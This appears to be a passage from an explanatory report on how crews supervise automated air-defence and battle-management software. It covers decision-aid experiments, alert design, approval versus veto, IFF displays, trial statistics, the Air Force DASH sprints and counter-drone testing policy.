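Eight expert teams tested an earlier version of the aid in simulated peacekeeping missions with many ambiguous aircraft. Each team did two scenarios with its usual displays and two with the aid added to them.

| Measure | Result with the aid |
|---|---|
| Critical aircraft and ships identified | More at the early and middle checks, no difference at the late one |
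| Timely defence against imminent threats | More likely |
| Warnings sent and radars aimed at suspects | No difference |
| Spoken exchanges of sensor data | Fewer |

The first, second and fourth results were statistically significant where the table reports a change. The researchers lacked the resources to test each display separately, but the improvement probably came from what the displays showed and not just from enthusiasm for new equipment. This is because teams with the aid asked less often about speed, height, electronic signals and identity, which it displayed. They asked no less often about where a track was on the map or how an aircraft had responded to a warning, and the tested version gave little help with either.

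The evidence that the aid would prevent another *Vincennes* is weaker. Officers rated the evidence panel highly for avoiding attacks on friendly and neutral aircraft, but the measured gains were in spotting and countering threats. The aid also took up a lot of attention. Observers checked once a minute, and officers were looking at the aid in 66% of those checks. Officers rated the text list of alerts harder to use than the graphical displays. Another panel, which compared each track with known threats, was so unpopular that the team dropped it.

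### Alerts and the eye-tracking aid

An alert is useful only if the crew still responds to it after seeing many others. In the earlier example of a radar that detects an aircraft on 80% of scans, suppose the software alerts the operator whenever a track misses three scans in a row. With 200 tracks, the number of new alerts per scan is

$$200 \times 0.8 \times 0.2^3 = 1.3$$

At one scan every ten seconds, that is nearly eight alerts a minute. Operators would soon ignore them, because the radar will detect four out of five of those aircraft on its next scan. Waiting for five missed scans reduces the rate to about one alert every three minutes, but an aircraft at 480 knots has then flown 6.7 nautical miles since its last detection, instead of four. The display can show the same information without an alarm by drawing a growing circle around each stale track, and the software can reserve the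 alarm for tracks near a firing zone.

Another way to reduce alerts is to leave out those about things the operator has already looked at. *Eyes on the Mission* (Jei, Demir and Sasangohar, 2026) tested this with 25 military students. Each student used three simulated drones to protect a convoy, watching several large screens and twice leaving the task to do something else. An eye tracker followed the student's gaze on the main map. If the student did not look at the relevant area within three seconds of an important event, such as the loss of a drone, the software displayed a message, changed a colour or flashed a red box.

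Each participant did one trial with the aid and one without. The score combined the convoy's remaining health (50%), completion time (35%) and reports of late air strikes (15%). Overall, students scored significantly higher with the aid (p = 0.013), but the difference was significant only among those who did the unaided trial first (p < 0.001), not among those who started with the aid (p = 0.770).

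The aid and practice may each have raised scores by a similar amount, so the two effects added up for students who got the aid second and canceled out for those who got it first. Or the aid may help only people who already know the task. The experiment cannot distinguish these explanations, which have different consequences for a new crew.

It is also unclear how the aid worked, because 88% of the students said they had not noticed the cues. Jei and colleagues suggest that people may use information they are not aware of seeing. Students did not make their first decision after an interruption significantly faster with the aid. For simple decisions, the median time was four seconds without the aid and five with it.

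Eye tracking has drawbacks. The researchers could not calibrate the tracker properly for two of the 25 students in the aided trial. The cues appeared on the main display, so a student who had turned away could miss them. The software treats a glance at a change as proof that the person has noticed it, although people sometimes look straight at a change without seeing it. In an air-defence post, this could suppress an alert that the operator needs.

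### When an explanation makes things worse

An explanation of a label can increase trust without making the crew any better at rejecting wrong labels, as in Tatasciore and colleagues' experiment. Suppose that a persuasive explanation makes a crew accept five percentage points more of all labels, right or wrong. If 75% of the labels are right, the crew's accuracy changes by

$$0.75 \times 5 - 0.25 \times 5 = +2.5\ \text{percentage points}$$

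In the quiet sector from the earlier example, where only 32% of hostile labels were right, the same explanation lowers accuracy by 1.8 percentage points. A designer who tested the explanation only in a busy exercise would think it was an improvement.

The TADMUS panel is a safer kind of explanation because it includes evidence against the label and facts that an officer can check. However, it takes time to read, and the officers found it most helpful when they had time to spare.

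### Approval or veto

Cook and Smallman call the third option for the engine fault (approval) "management by consent" and the fourth (veto) "management by exception", but they did not test one against the other. Cummings and Mitchell's small drone experiment came closer to such a test and gave some support to the veto, but the veto system also did more of the work.

The choice matters most when the operator does not respond. Suppose the software proposes 100 engagements, 90 against attackers and ten against friendly aircraft. The crew has time to review 70, in the same proportions, and judges them all correctly.

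| | Attackers engaged | Attackers missed | Friendly aircraft fired at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | 63 | 27 | 0 |
| Veto | 90 | 0 | 3 |

Compared with a veto, requiring approval lets nine more attackers through for each friendly aircraft it saves. A faster crew would reduce both numbers but not the ratio, which equals the odds that a proposal is correct. Those odds may be much higher if ballistic missiles are the only targets, which favours a veto. Approval is far easier to justify for the hostile labels in the quiet sector, where there are more than two wrong proposals for every correct one. A console can therefore use a veto for one type of target and approval for another, but the operator must be able to see which applies to each track.

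Approval prompts and countdowns both have drawbacks. Crews may approve prompts out of habit. A countdown draws attention to the track with the least time left, which may not be the most doubtful one. A "hold" button that pauses a countdown would give the operator time to investigate, but an attacker would get closer during the pause.

### Single commands and prepared plans

Operators can also save time by calling up a prepared plan instead of giving one command after another. For an unidentified aircraft, the steps might be to request an IFF reply, send a radio warning, ask a neighbouring ship for its view, point a camera and alert the captain at 20 miles. If each command takes six seconds, entering all five for four aircraft takes two minutes. Calling up the plan and changing one step might take ten seconds per aircraft, or 40 seconds for all four.

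The TADMUS aid has a display of this kind, the Response Manager. It charts the planned actions with the best time for each, and marks those the crew has taken. In the earlier analysis, officers chose 94% of their actions by recognising a tactic that fitted the rules of engagement, and the display suits that way of working. Officers who tried the aid wanted to customise the list of actions.

St. John, a researcher at the company that helped develop the Response Manager, tested whether the aid should offer the same options for every aircraft or a list tailored to each type. Trained naval officers viewed snapshots of air-warfare situations in the experiment. Tailoring reduces clutter but may leave out an option the officer needs. This risk is greatest when the aircraft is mislabeled. For example, a plan for a hostile fighter might omit a call to civil air traffic control that could reveal the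 aircraft is an airliner. Each tailored plan should therefore keep at least one step that checks the label, even though this makes the list longer.

Adjusting a plan can also break a rule that the original plan followed. Hughes, Rothwell and colleagues (2015), in *Supervisory Presentation for Research, Information, Integration and Testing (SPRINT)*, describe a US Air Force tool that checks for this. The team designed it by asking experienced staff to think aloud while they worked through a convoy escort with too few drones to cover every task. The operator writes the mission's limits in English, such as a zone that drones must never enter. The tool converts these limits into formal logic, and other software checks the drones' routes and tasks against them. The check can catch only violations of limits that someone has written down, and it is misleading if the formal version does not match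 what the operator meant.

### Redesigning the IFF display

A console might show two tracks marked "unknown", each with an empty IFF field. Track 17 replied correctly until 21:14, while track 23 has never replied. To judge how suspicious each silence is, the supervisor needs to know whether the aircraft has ever replied, whether its track has since crossed another, and whether the crew's own IFF equipment is working, but the screen shows none of this.

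In the earlier example, 5% of friendly aircraft failed to answer, and a silent aircraft had a 31% chance of being friendly. For track 17, assume first that it has stayed well away from other aircraft, with only a 0.1% chance that its label has moved to a hostile one. If a friendly aircraft again has a 5% chance of falling silent, the chance that track 17 is still friendly is

$$\frac{0.999 \times 0.05}{0.999 \times 0.05 + 0.001} = 98\%$$

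If track 17 has crossed another track and the chance of such a swap is 10%, the result drops to 31%, the same as if the aircraft had never replied. If a fault in the crew's own equipment makes it miss half of all friendly replies, an aircraft that has never answered has an 83% chance of being friendly.

| What happened | Chance it is friendly | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never replied, equipment working | 31% | Unknown, IFF blank | Unknown; no reply to 12 requests |
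| Never replied, equipment missing half of replies | 83% | Unknown, IFF blank | Unknown; IFF unreliable since 21:05 |
| Stopped replying, no crossing | 98% | Unknown, IFF blank | Dashed friendly outline; last reply 21:14 |
| Stopped replying, then crossed another track | 31% | Unknown, IFF blank | Unknown; last reply 21:14; crossed track 31 at 21:15 |

The new display leaves out the percentages, which rest on assumptions, and shows times and events the operator can check. Selecting the track brings up its earlier replies and two controls, one to request another reply and one to ask a neighbouring unit. In automatic mode, a track with a dashed outline needs approval before the system can fire at it.

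If the software misses a swap, however, a hostile aircraft may inherit the dashed outline and gain time while the crew checks it. The outline should therefore disappear at the first sign of a swap, such as a sudden change of height, or when a time limit set by the commander expires. A shorter limit gives a hostile aircraft less time but ends the protection sooner for friendly aircraft with broken transponders.

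The system can check its own IFF equipment by counting replies from aircraft that report their positions over the data link. If many of these aircraft stop replying at the same time, the system shows one warning for the whole screen instead of one for each track. The check doesn't work when the link is down, so the screen should then show "IFF not checked" instead of a blank space. The warning stays on until someone tests the equipment and clears it, so operators who come on watch in the meantime will see it.

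## Testing the operator and the system together

Only a trial with real crews can show whether a display like this prevents mistakes. Testing the software on recorded radar data and the crew in a classroom is easier, but both can pass those tests and still fail when the crew uses the software.

Suppose the software mislabels 2% of tracks. In a separate test, a crew checks 100 labelled tracks, knowing that some labels are wrong, and finds 18 of the 20 errors. If the crew missed the same 10% of errors in service, one track in 500 would keep a wrong label. But errors in service may come hours apart, and the software tends to make them where the evidence is poor, so the crew has poor evidence too. If the crew then catches only 30% of them, 1.4% of tracks keep a wrong label, seven times the estimate from the separate tests.

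Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006), in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, describe a "Catch-22" in which designers automate a job because they think the machine does it better than people, then rely on people to notice when the machine is wrong. Hawley and his co-authors use "positive human control" to mean a decision to fire or hold that rests on conscious problem-solving instead of uncritical acceptance of the system's recommendation. Careful and careless crews both approve a correct recommendation, so testers have to see how a crew responds to a wrong one.

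### Measuring the tracker, the person and the pair

To score a tracker, testers need to know where every aircraft really was, either from a simulator or from recorders on board.

| Tracker measure | How to calculate it | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Share of the time aircraft were in coverage that they had a track | A swapped label leaves it at 100% |
| Continuity | Track breaks and swaps per hour of flight | A tracker that finds only easy aircraft scores well |
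| False tracks | Tracks per hour that match no real object | Deleting doubtful tracks improves it but may remove real aircraft |
| Correct identity | Share of tracks with the right label, counted separately for friendly, hostile and civil aircraft | An average over all tracks hides errors in a rare class |

The best-known test of a person's situation awareness is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). The tester freezes a simulation without warning, blanks the screens and asks questions such as where track 17 is, whether it is climbing and what it will reach next. The tester compares the answers with the simulator's record. The technique works only where the tester can stop the action. It also penalises an operator who doesn't remember a track's height but knows where to find it.

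For workload, many researchers use the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX). After a session, participants rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how badly they think they did, each from 0 to 100. In the full version they also compare the six scales in pairs, and each scale's weight $w$ is the number of its 15 comparisons that it wins:

$$\text{workload} = \frac{\sum w_i r_i}{15}$$

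A workload score means little unless the testers state whether they weighted the ratings. For example, an operator might rate mental demand 80, time pressure 70, effort 60, frustration 40, poor performance 30 and physical demand 10. If the weights in that order are 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, the weighted score is 65, but the plain average is 48. A low score can also be a bad sign, because a bored operator may have stopped watching.

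The most important measures are of how well the crew and the software perform together. Suppose that in a trial with 400 tracks, the software alone labels 360 correctly and the crew alone labels 340. When they work together, the crew corrects 24 of the software's 40 errors but also overrules some correct labels.

| Arrangement | Correct labels out of 400 |
|---|---|
| Crew alone | 340 |
| Software alone | 360 |
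| Together, with 18 correct labels overruled | 366 |
| Together, with 30 correct labels overruled | 354 |

A tester who counted only the errors caught would score both joint results at 60%. But when the crew overrules 30 correct labels, the crew and software together do worse than the software alone, though still better than the crew alone.

Evaluators should measure time to intervene from the moment evidence of the error was available, and report the share of corrections made within the veto window. If the window is 35 seconds, a crew with a median time of 20 seconds may still be too late for a quarter of the errors.

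### What eye tracking adds

Eye tracking shows where a person looked, which people often can't report accurately afterwards. Peters, Surana and Bertuccelli (2015), in *Eye-Tracking Metrics for Task-Based Supervisory Control*, used it in a pilot study of RESCHU, a simulator in which one person supervises several unmanned vehicles. Four men each completed a ten-minute mission, two with four vehicles and two with eight. They searched camera images for targets and tried to keep the vehicles out of hazard areas that appeared and disappeared on a map. They could not steer the vehicles themselves, so to change a route they chose how much damage to tolerate and requested a new plan from the software.

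The equipment produced complete gaze data for only two of the four.

| Share of gaze data | Newcomer, four vehicles | Expert, eight vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded during image searches | 78% | 70% |
| On the camera image while searching | 89.7% | 78.3% |
| On the map while searching | 4.2% | 1.0% |
| On the map at other times | 50.9% | 43.9% |

Both men spent most of the mission searching images, and while doing so they hardly looked at the map where new hazards appeared. Two people are too few to establish typical behaviour, and Peters and colleagues present the study as a source of ideas for later experiments.

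All four participants also filled in a usability questionnaire with a maximum score of 100. The two who supervised four vehicles gave RESCHU 21.4 and 32.1, while the two who supervised eight both gave it 71.4. But the two with eight vehicles had used RESCHU before, so the difference may reflect their experience, the number of vehicles, or both. Everyone complained that the text was too small. The two men whose gaze data were incomplete had squinted and leaned towards the screen, which supports the complaint.

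Peters and colleagues suggest enlarging the camera image and shrinking the map during a search. They did not test this, and it might make supervision worse. Gaze data show how people use the present layout, and a supervisor who almost never checks the map may need a stronger reminder to look at it rather than a smaller map.

### A trial, step by step

Suppose an army wants to know whether Patriot-style crews will stop a launch at a friendly aircraft that the software has labelled hostile.

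1. **Define failure first.** Here it is a launch at the mislabelled aircraft. Testers who choose the pass mark after seeing the results can make almost any system pass.
2. **Use representative crews.** Drzymala and colleagues' trainers had far more experience with Patriot than their operators, so a trial with trainers would flatter the system. Some sessions should begin late in a long shift.
3. **Plant rare faults.** Each session lasts four hours and contains one wrong label, for example after two tracks cross. The crews don't know when it will come or what it will look like, and a few extra sessions contain no fault at all. The Defense Science Board asked for something close to this in Patriot training in 2004, when it recommended confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises".
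4. **Add interference.** Half the sessions include jamming or a failed data link.
5. **Vary the decision authority.** In half the sessions the crew must approve each launch, and in the other half it has a veto.
6. **Compare.** The same crews face similar raids without automated labels, and the testers also run every raid with the software alone.

There are six kinds of session: automated with approval, automated with veto, and manual, each with and without interference. If 15 crews do each kind once, that makes 90 sessions, or 360 hours, not counting the extra sessions. Different crews should do the sessions in different orders. Otherwise, improvement from practice could be mistaken for a benefit of whichever kind came last, the same ambiguity as in Jei and colleagues' eye-tracking experiment.

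Such trials need a simulator that can shift tasks between the operator and the computer. In 1994 Hawley found few facilities suitable for studying people in automated air defence, and described one that a contractor was building for the US Army on an ordinary desktop computer. The first prototype, finished in January 1993, reproduced the decision logic of the Missile Minder command system. The second was to let researchers choose from a menu which measures of crew and system performance to record. The third was to add an expert system so that tasks could be reassigned during a run.

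The US Air Force now runs many of its experiments at the Shadow Operations Center-Nellis, an unclassified site in Las Vegas. According to ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*, the government owns the software that connects competing companies' tools to the test environment there. Testers can therefore give every tool the same problem. Allies and companies can take part more easily because the site is unclassified, but this also limits how closely scenarios can follow an opponent's secret methods. Exercises with real radars and aircraft include real clutter and weather, but safety rules restrict which faults testers may introduce.

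### How many trials are enough?

The design above gives 60 automated sessions with a planted fault. Suppose the crews stop the launch in all 60. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of a clean record is $(1-p)^{60}$. The highest rate that would still produce such a record at least one time in 20 is the upper limit at 95% confidence:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/60} = 4.9\%$$

Sixty successes therefore don't rule out a system that fails nearly once in every 20 faults. To show a rate below one in 1,000, the testers need

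$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999} \approx 3{,}000$$

trials without a failure. With one fault per four-hour session, that is 12,000 hours, or 100 eight-hour days for each of the 15 crews. If one trial fails, the requirement rises to about 4,700.

The result is weaker still for any one condition. Only 15 of the sessions combine a veto with interference, and 15 successes leave an upper limit of 18% on the failure rate. The calculation also assumes that trials are independent. If each crew either always spots this kind of fault or never does, the 60 sessions contain only 15 independent results, and the limit is again 18%.

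Planting faults helps because testers don't have to wait for the software to make a mistake. They can measure how often it mislabels friendly aircraft by running it on many thousands of recorded tracks, without a crew. If it does so once in 200 times, and crews miss at most 4.9% of such errors, the combined rate is

$$0.005 \times 0.049 = 0.00024$$

or about one friendly aircraft in 4,100. Sixty sessions with crews can therefore support a claim that would otherwise take thousands. The estimate holds only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones and the recorded tracks resemble those the battery will meet, which an opponent will try to prevent.

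### The Air Force's DASH experiments

The Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH, is one of the largest public tests of people working with military AI. Each sprint lasts about two weeks and brings battle managers together with software developers. The first, described in the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, took place in 2025 with American and Canadian operators. According to Breaking Defense, the Air Force claimed that AI made planning seven times faster with no more mistakes than people made.

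For DASH 2 that summer, six company teams and one military team built software to choose the best available weapon for a target that someone had already identified. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) explains that developers first watched crews work without help. The final demonstrations then compared people alone with people using the tools. DASH 3, later that year, also had seven teams, with operators from the United States, Canada and Britain. It covered broader plans, such as a bomber's route together with its refuelling, reconnaissance and cyber support. *Human-Machine Teaming in Battle Management*, from the US military's news service DVIDS, gives the official results.

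| | DASH 2 | DASH 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Time for machines | Under 10 seconds | Under a minute |
| Time for people | About 16 minutes | About 19 minutes |
| Quality of machine plans | "On par" with people's | 97% viable for the best tool |
| Quality of people's plans | No percentage published | 48% viable |

The speed claims for DASH 2 depend on what is counted. Officially, machines generated 30 times more options than people did. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* quotes an official who recalled ten machine plans in about eight seconds and three human plans in 16 minutes. The machine therefore produced about three times as many plans, at a rate per second that Breaking Defense calculates was 400 times higher. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem.

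None of these figures includes the time a person needs to check the plans. If each plan takes a minute to check, ten plans take ten minutes, and the advantage over 16 minutes of human planning is modest. The checks matter because, according to the same official, some of the machine plans were not viable. Breaking Defense reports that the errors were subtle, such as failing to account for the sensor the weather required. The Department of War also mentions a tool that gave valid recommendations 70% of the time, and says one change to the algorithm would have raised this above 90%.

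DASH 3 looks much more favourable to the machines, and Breaking Defense (2026) contrasts it with other recent Air Force tests in which planning software made subtle errors. However, 97% is the best tool's score, so luck may have contributed. If seven tools each made 30 plans, and each plan had an 80% chance of being viable, the best tool would score about 90% on average. That much luck would not explain a gap between 97% and 48%, but a buyer shouldn't expect the winner to score 97% again. The simulation also didn't fully model weather. Staff manually announced effects such as a closed airfield, so the good result doesn't show that developers had solved the weather problem from DASH 2.

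According to the organisers, nobody observed the software inventing false information. One initially sceptical participant said that some outputs were "about 80% solutions" and that working with them increased her trust. But the published results don't show how many bad machine plans operators accepted or how many good ones they rejected. For DASH 3, the results compare people with machines but don't include a score for the two working together. The Air Force Research Laboratory's human-performance specialists collected data on workload and teamwork during DASH 2, but the official account contains no workload figures. The experiments therefore provide good evidence that software can propose plans quickly, but only weak evidence about how well people supervise it.

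The series continued in May 2026, when the Air Force combined several tools in one experiment. Its director told DefenseScoop that early trends again showed faster decisions, although the analysis was not finished. In a later sprint, a US Space Force officer led a joint crew. The laboratory's leader for that sprint said workload data supported the idea that air and space operators face similar demands.

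### Updates and logs

A software update can make test results out of date. Suppose the previous version mislabelled 40 of 1,000 recorded tracks and the new one mislabels 30. The new version makes fewer errors, but if 20 of the 30 are new, crews will meet mistakes they have never learned to expect. Testers can easily find such changes by running both versions on the same recordings and listing every track where the labels differ. Retraining a learned classifier can change any label, so testers should rerun all the recordings even when the developers meant to fix only one problem.

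The recordings don't include a crew, however, so a short session with operators should follow each update and concentrate on the new errors. Changes to the display, the launch rules or the veto window directly alter the operator's job and justify a full trial. A new kind of decoy may also justify one, even if the software hasn't changed.

Both replays and investigations depend on logs. A useful log contains the detections, each label with its source and time, the software version, the mode and orders in force, what each console displayed, and what every operator entered or said. All entries should be timed by the same clock. If the clocks in the launch recorder and the console recorder differ by five seconds, investigators may be unable to tell whether a veto came before or after the missile launched.

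Even a complete log has limits. The tapes from *Vincennes* recorded which track numbers operators called up, but not whether they read the figures. Auditors could use logs from routine service to count how often crews overrule the software, and check later whether the crew or the software was right.

### Faster approval for counter-drone systems

American policy is putting pressure on this kind of testing, most visibly for equipment that detects and stops small drones. In March 2026 Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which leads the Pentagon's work in this field, adopted standard testing guidelines. In April the Department of War Office of Inspector General began evaluating how far the armed services had followed the task force's policy on testing, buying and using such equipment, as announced in its *Evaluation of the Military Services’ Implementation of Joint Interagency Task Force 401*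 (2026). It announced the evaluation again in June.

Defense Secretary Hegseth's memo of 28 September then changed how officials should treat existing evidence. ExecutiveGov reports that approvers must use another service's or federal agency's documentation if it has already cleared a component, a use or a test result for commanders who face the same threat. When testing indicates "low or manageable risk", approvers will issue interim, conditional or time-limited approvals while the longer paperwork continues. An applicant who hears nothing for 30 days must notify Hegseth's office.

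Anyone who refuses a request must sign an explanation and send it to the task force. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a revised memo dated 5 November tells officials to record delays and denials as a "risk of inaction". The revision also changed which lawyer receives completed legal reviews.

The argument for speed is serious. Unauthorised drones have appeared over American bases more often, and a two-year test may cover drones that nobody flies any more by the time it ends. Reusing data also allows stronger statistical conclusions. If two bases each run 60 trials without a failure under the same conditions, combining their results lowers the upper limit on the failure rate from 4.9% to 2.5%. An interim approval can also produce evidence from real use. Under the memo, however, delivering or testing a system counts as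 a success only if trained operators can use it lawfully and safely.

But test results carry over from one base to another more easily for equipment than for crews. A jammer's range may be much the same at two bases with similar terrain, but operators' ability to tell a drone from a balloon depends on their training, on local air traffic and on whom they can telephone. The department's press release, reprinted by The St. Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, says that services will not repeat a weapons safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. It doesn't say whether a less experienced crew counts as a material change, or who decides whether a software update does.

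*Defending the Homeland*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, describes an incident near El Paso in February 2026 in which border officers used a laser on loan from the Pentagon against what they took for drug smugglers' drones. The targets were metallic party balloons. The officers had not coordinated with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which then temporarily closed the airspace within 11 miles of the city's airport. The laser may have worked perfectly, but a test of the laser alone would not have covered the failures in identification and coordination. Because the incident came before the memo, it is evidence about the risk of hurried use, not about the memo's effects.

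A November agreement between five federal departments addresses part of this risk. Airforce Technology's *US agencies form ‘whole-of-government’ pact to counter drone threats* reports that the departments will share test data and work together on field tests. The FAA will assess the safety of proposed systems and can restrict airspace if it thinks the remaining risk is too high. DefenseScoop's *Agencies agree to counter unauthorized drones without compromising civilian safety* (2026) notes that jamming can disrupt the radars, radios and satellite navigation of passing airliners. It also notes that the departments have not published the agreement's text.

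Under the memo's rules, refusing takes more work than approving, since a refusal needs a signed explanation and the press release mentions no such requirement for an approval. After 60 trials without a failure, an official facing a deadline could reasonably call the risk manageable, although the true failure rate might be nearly 5%. An interim approval would be easier to defend if it required a person to approve each shot, kept the system away from air routes, and expired on a fixed date unless someone had examined the logs.
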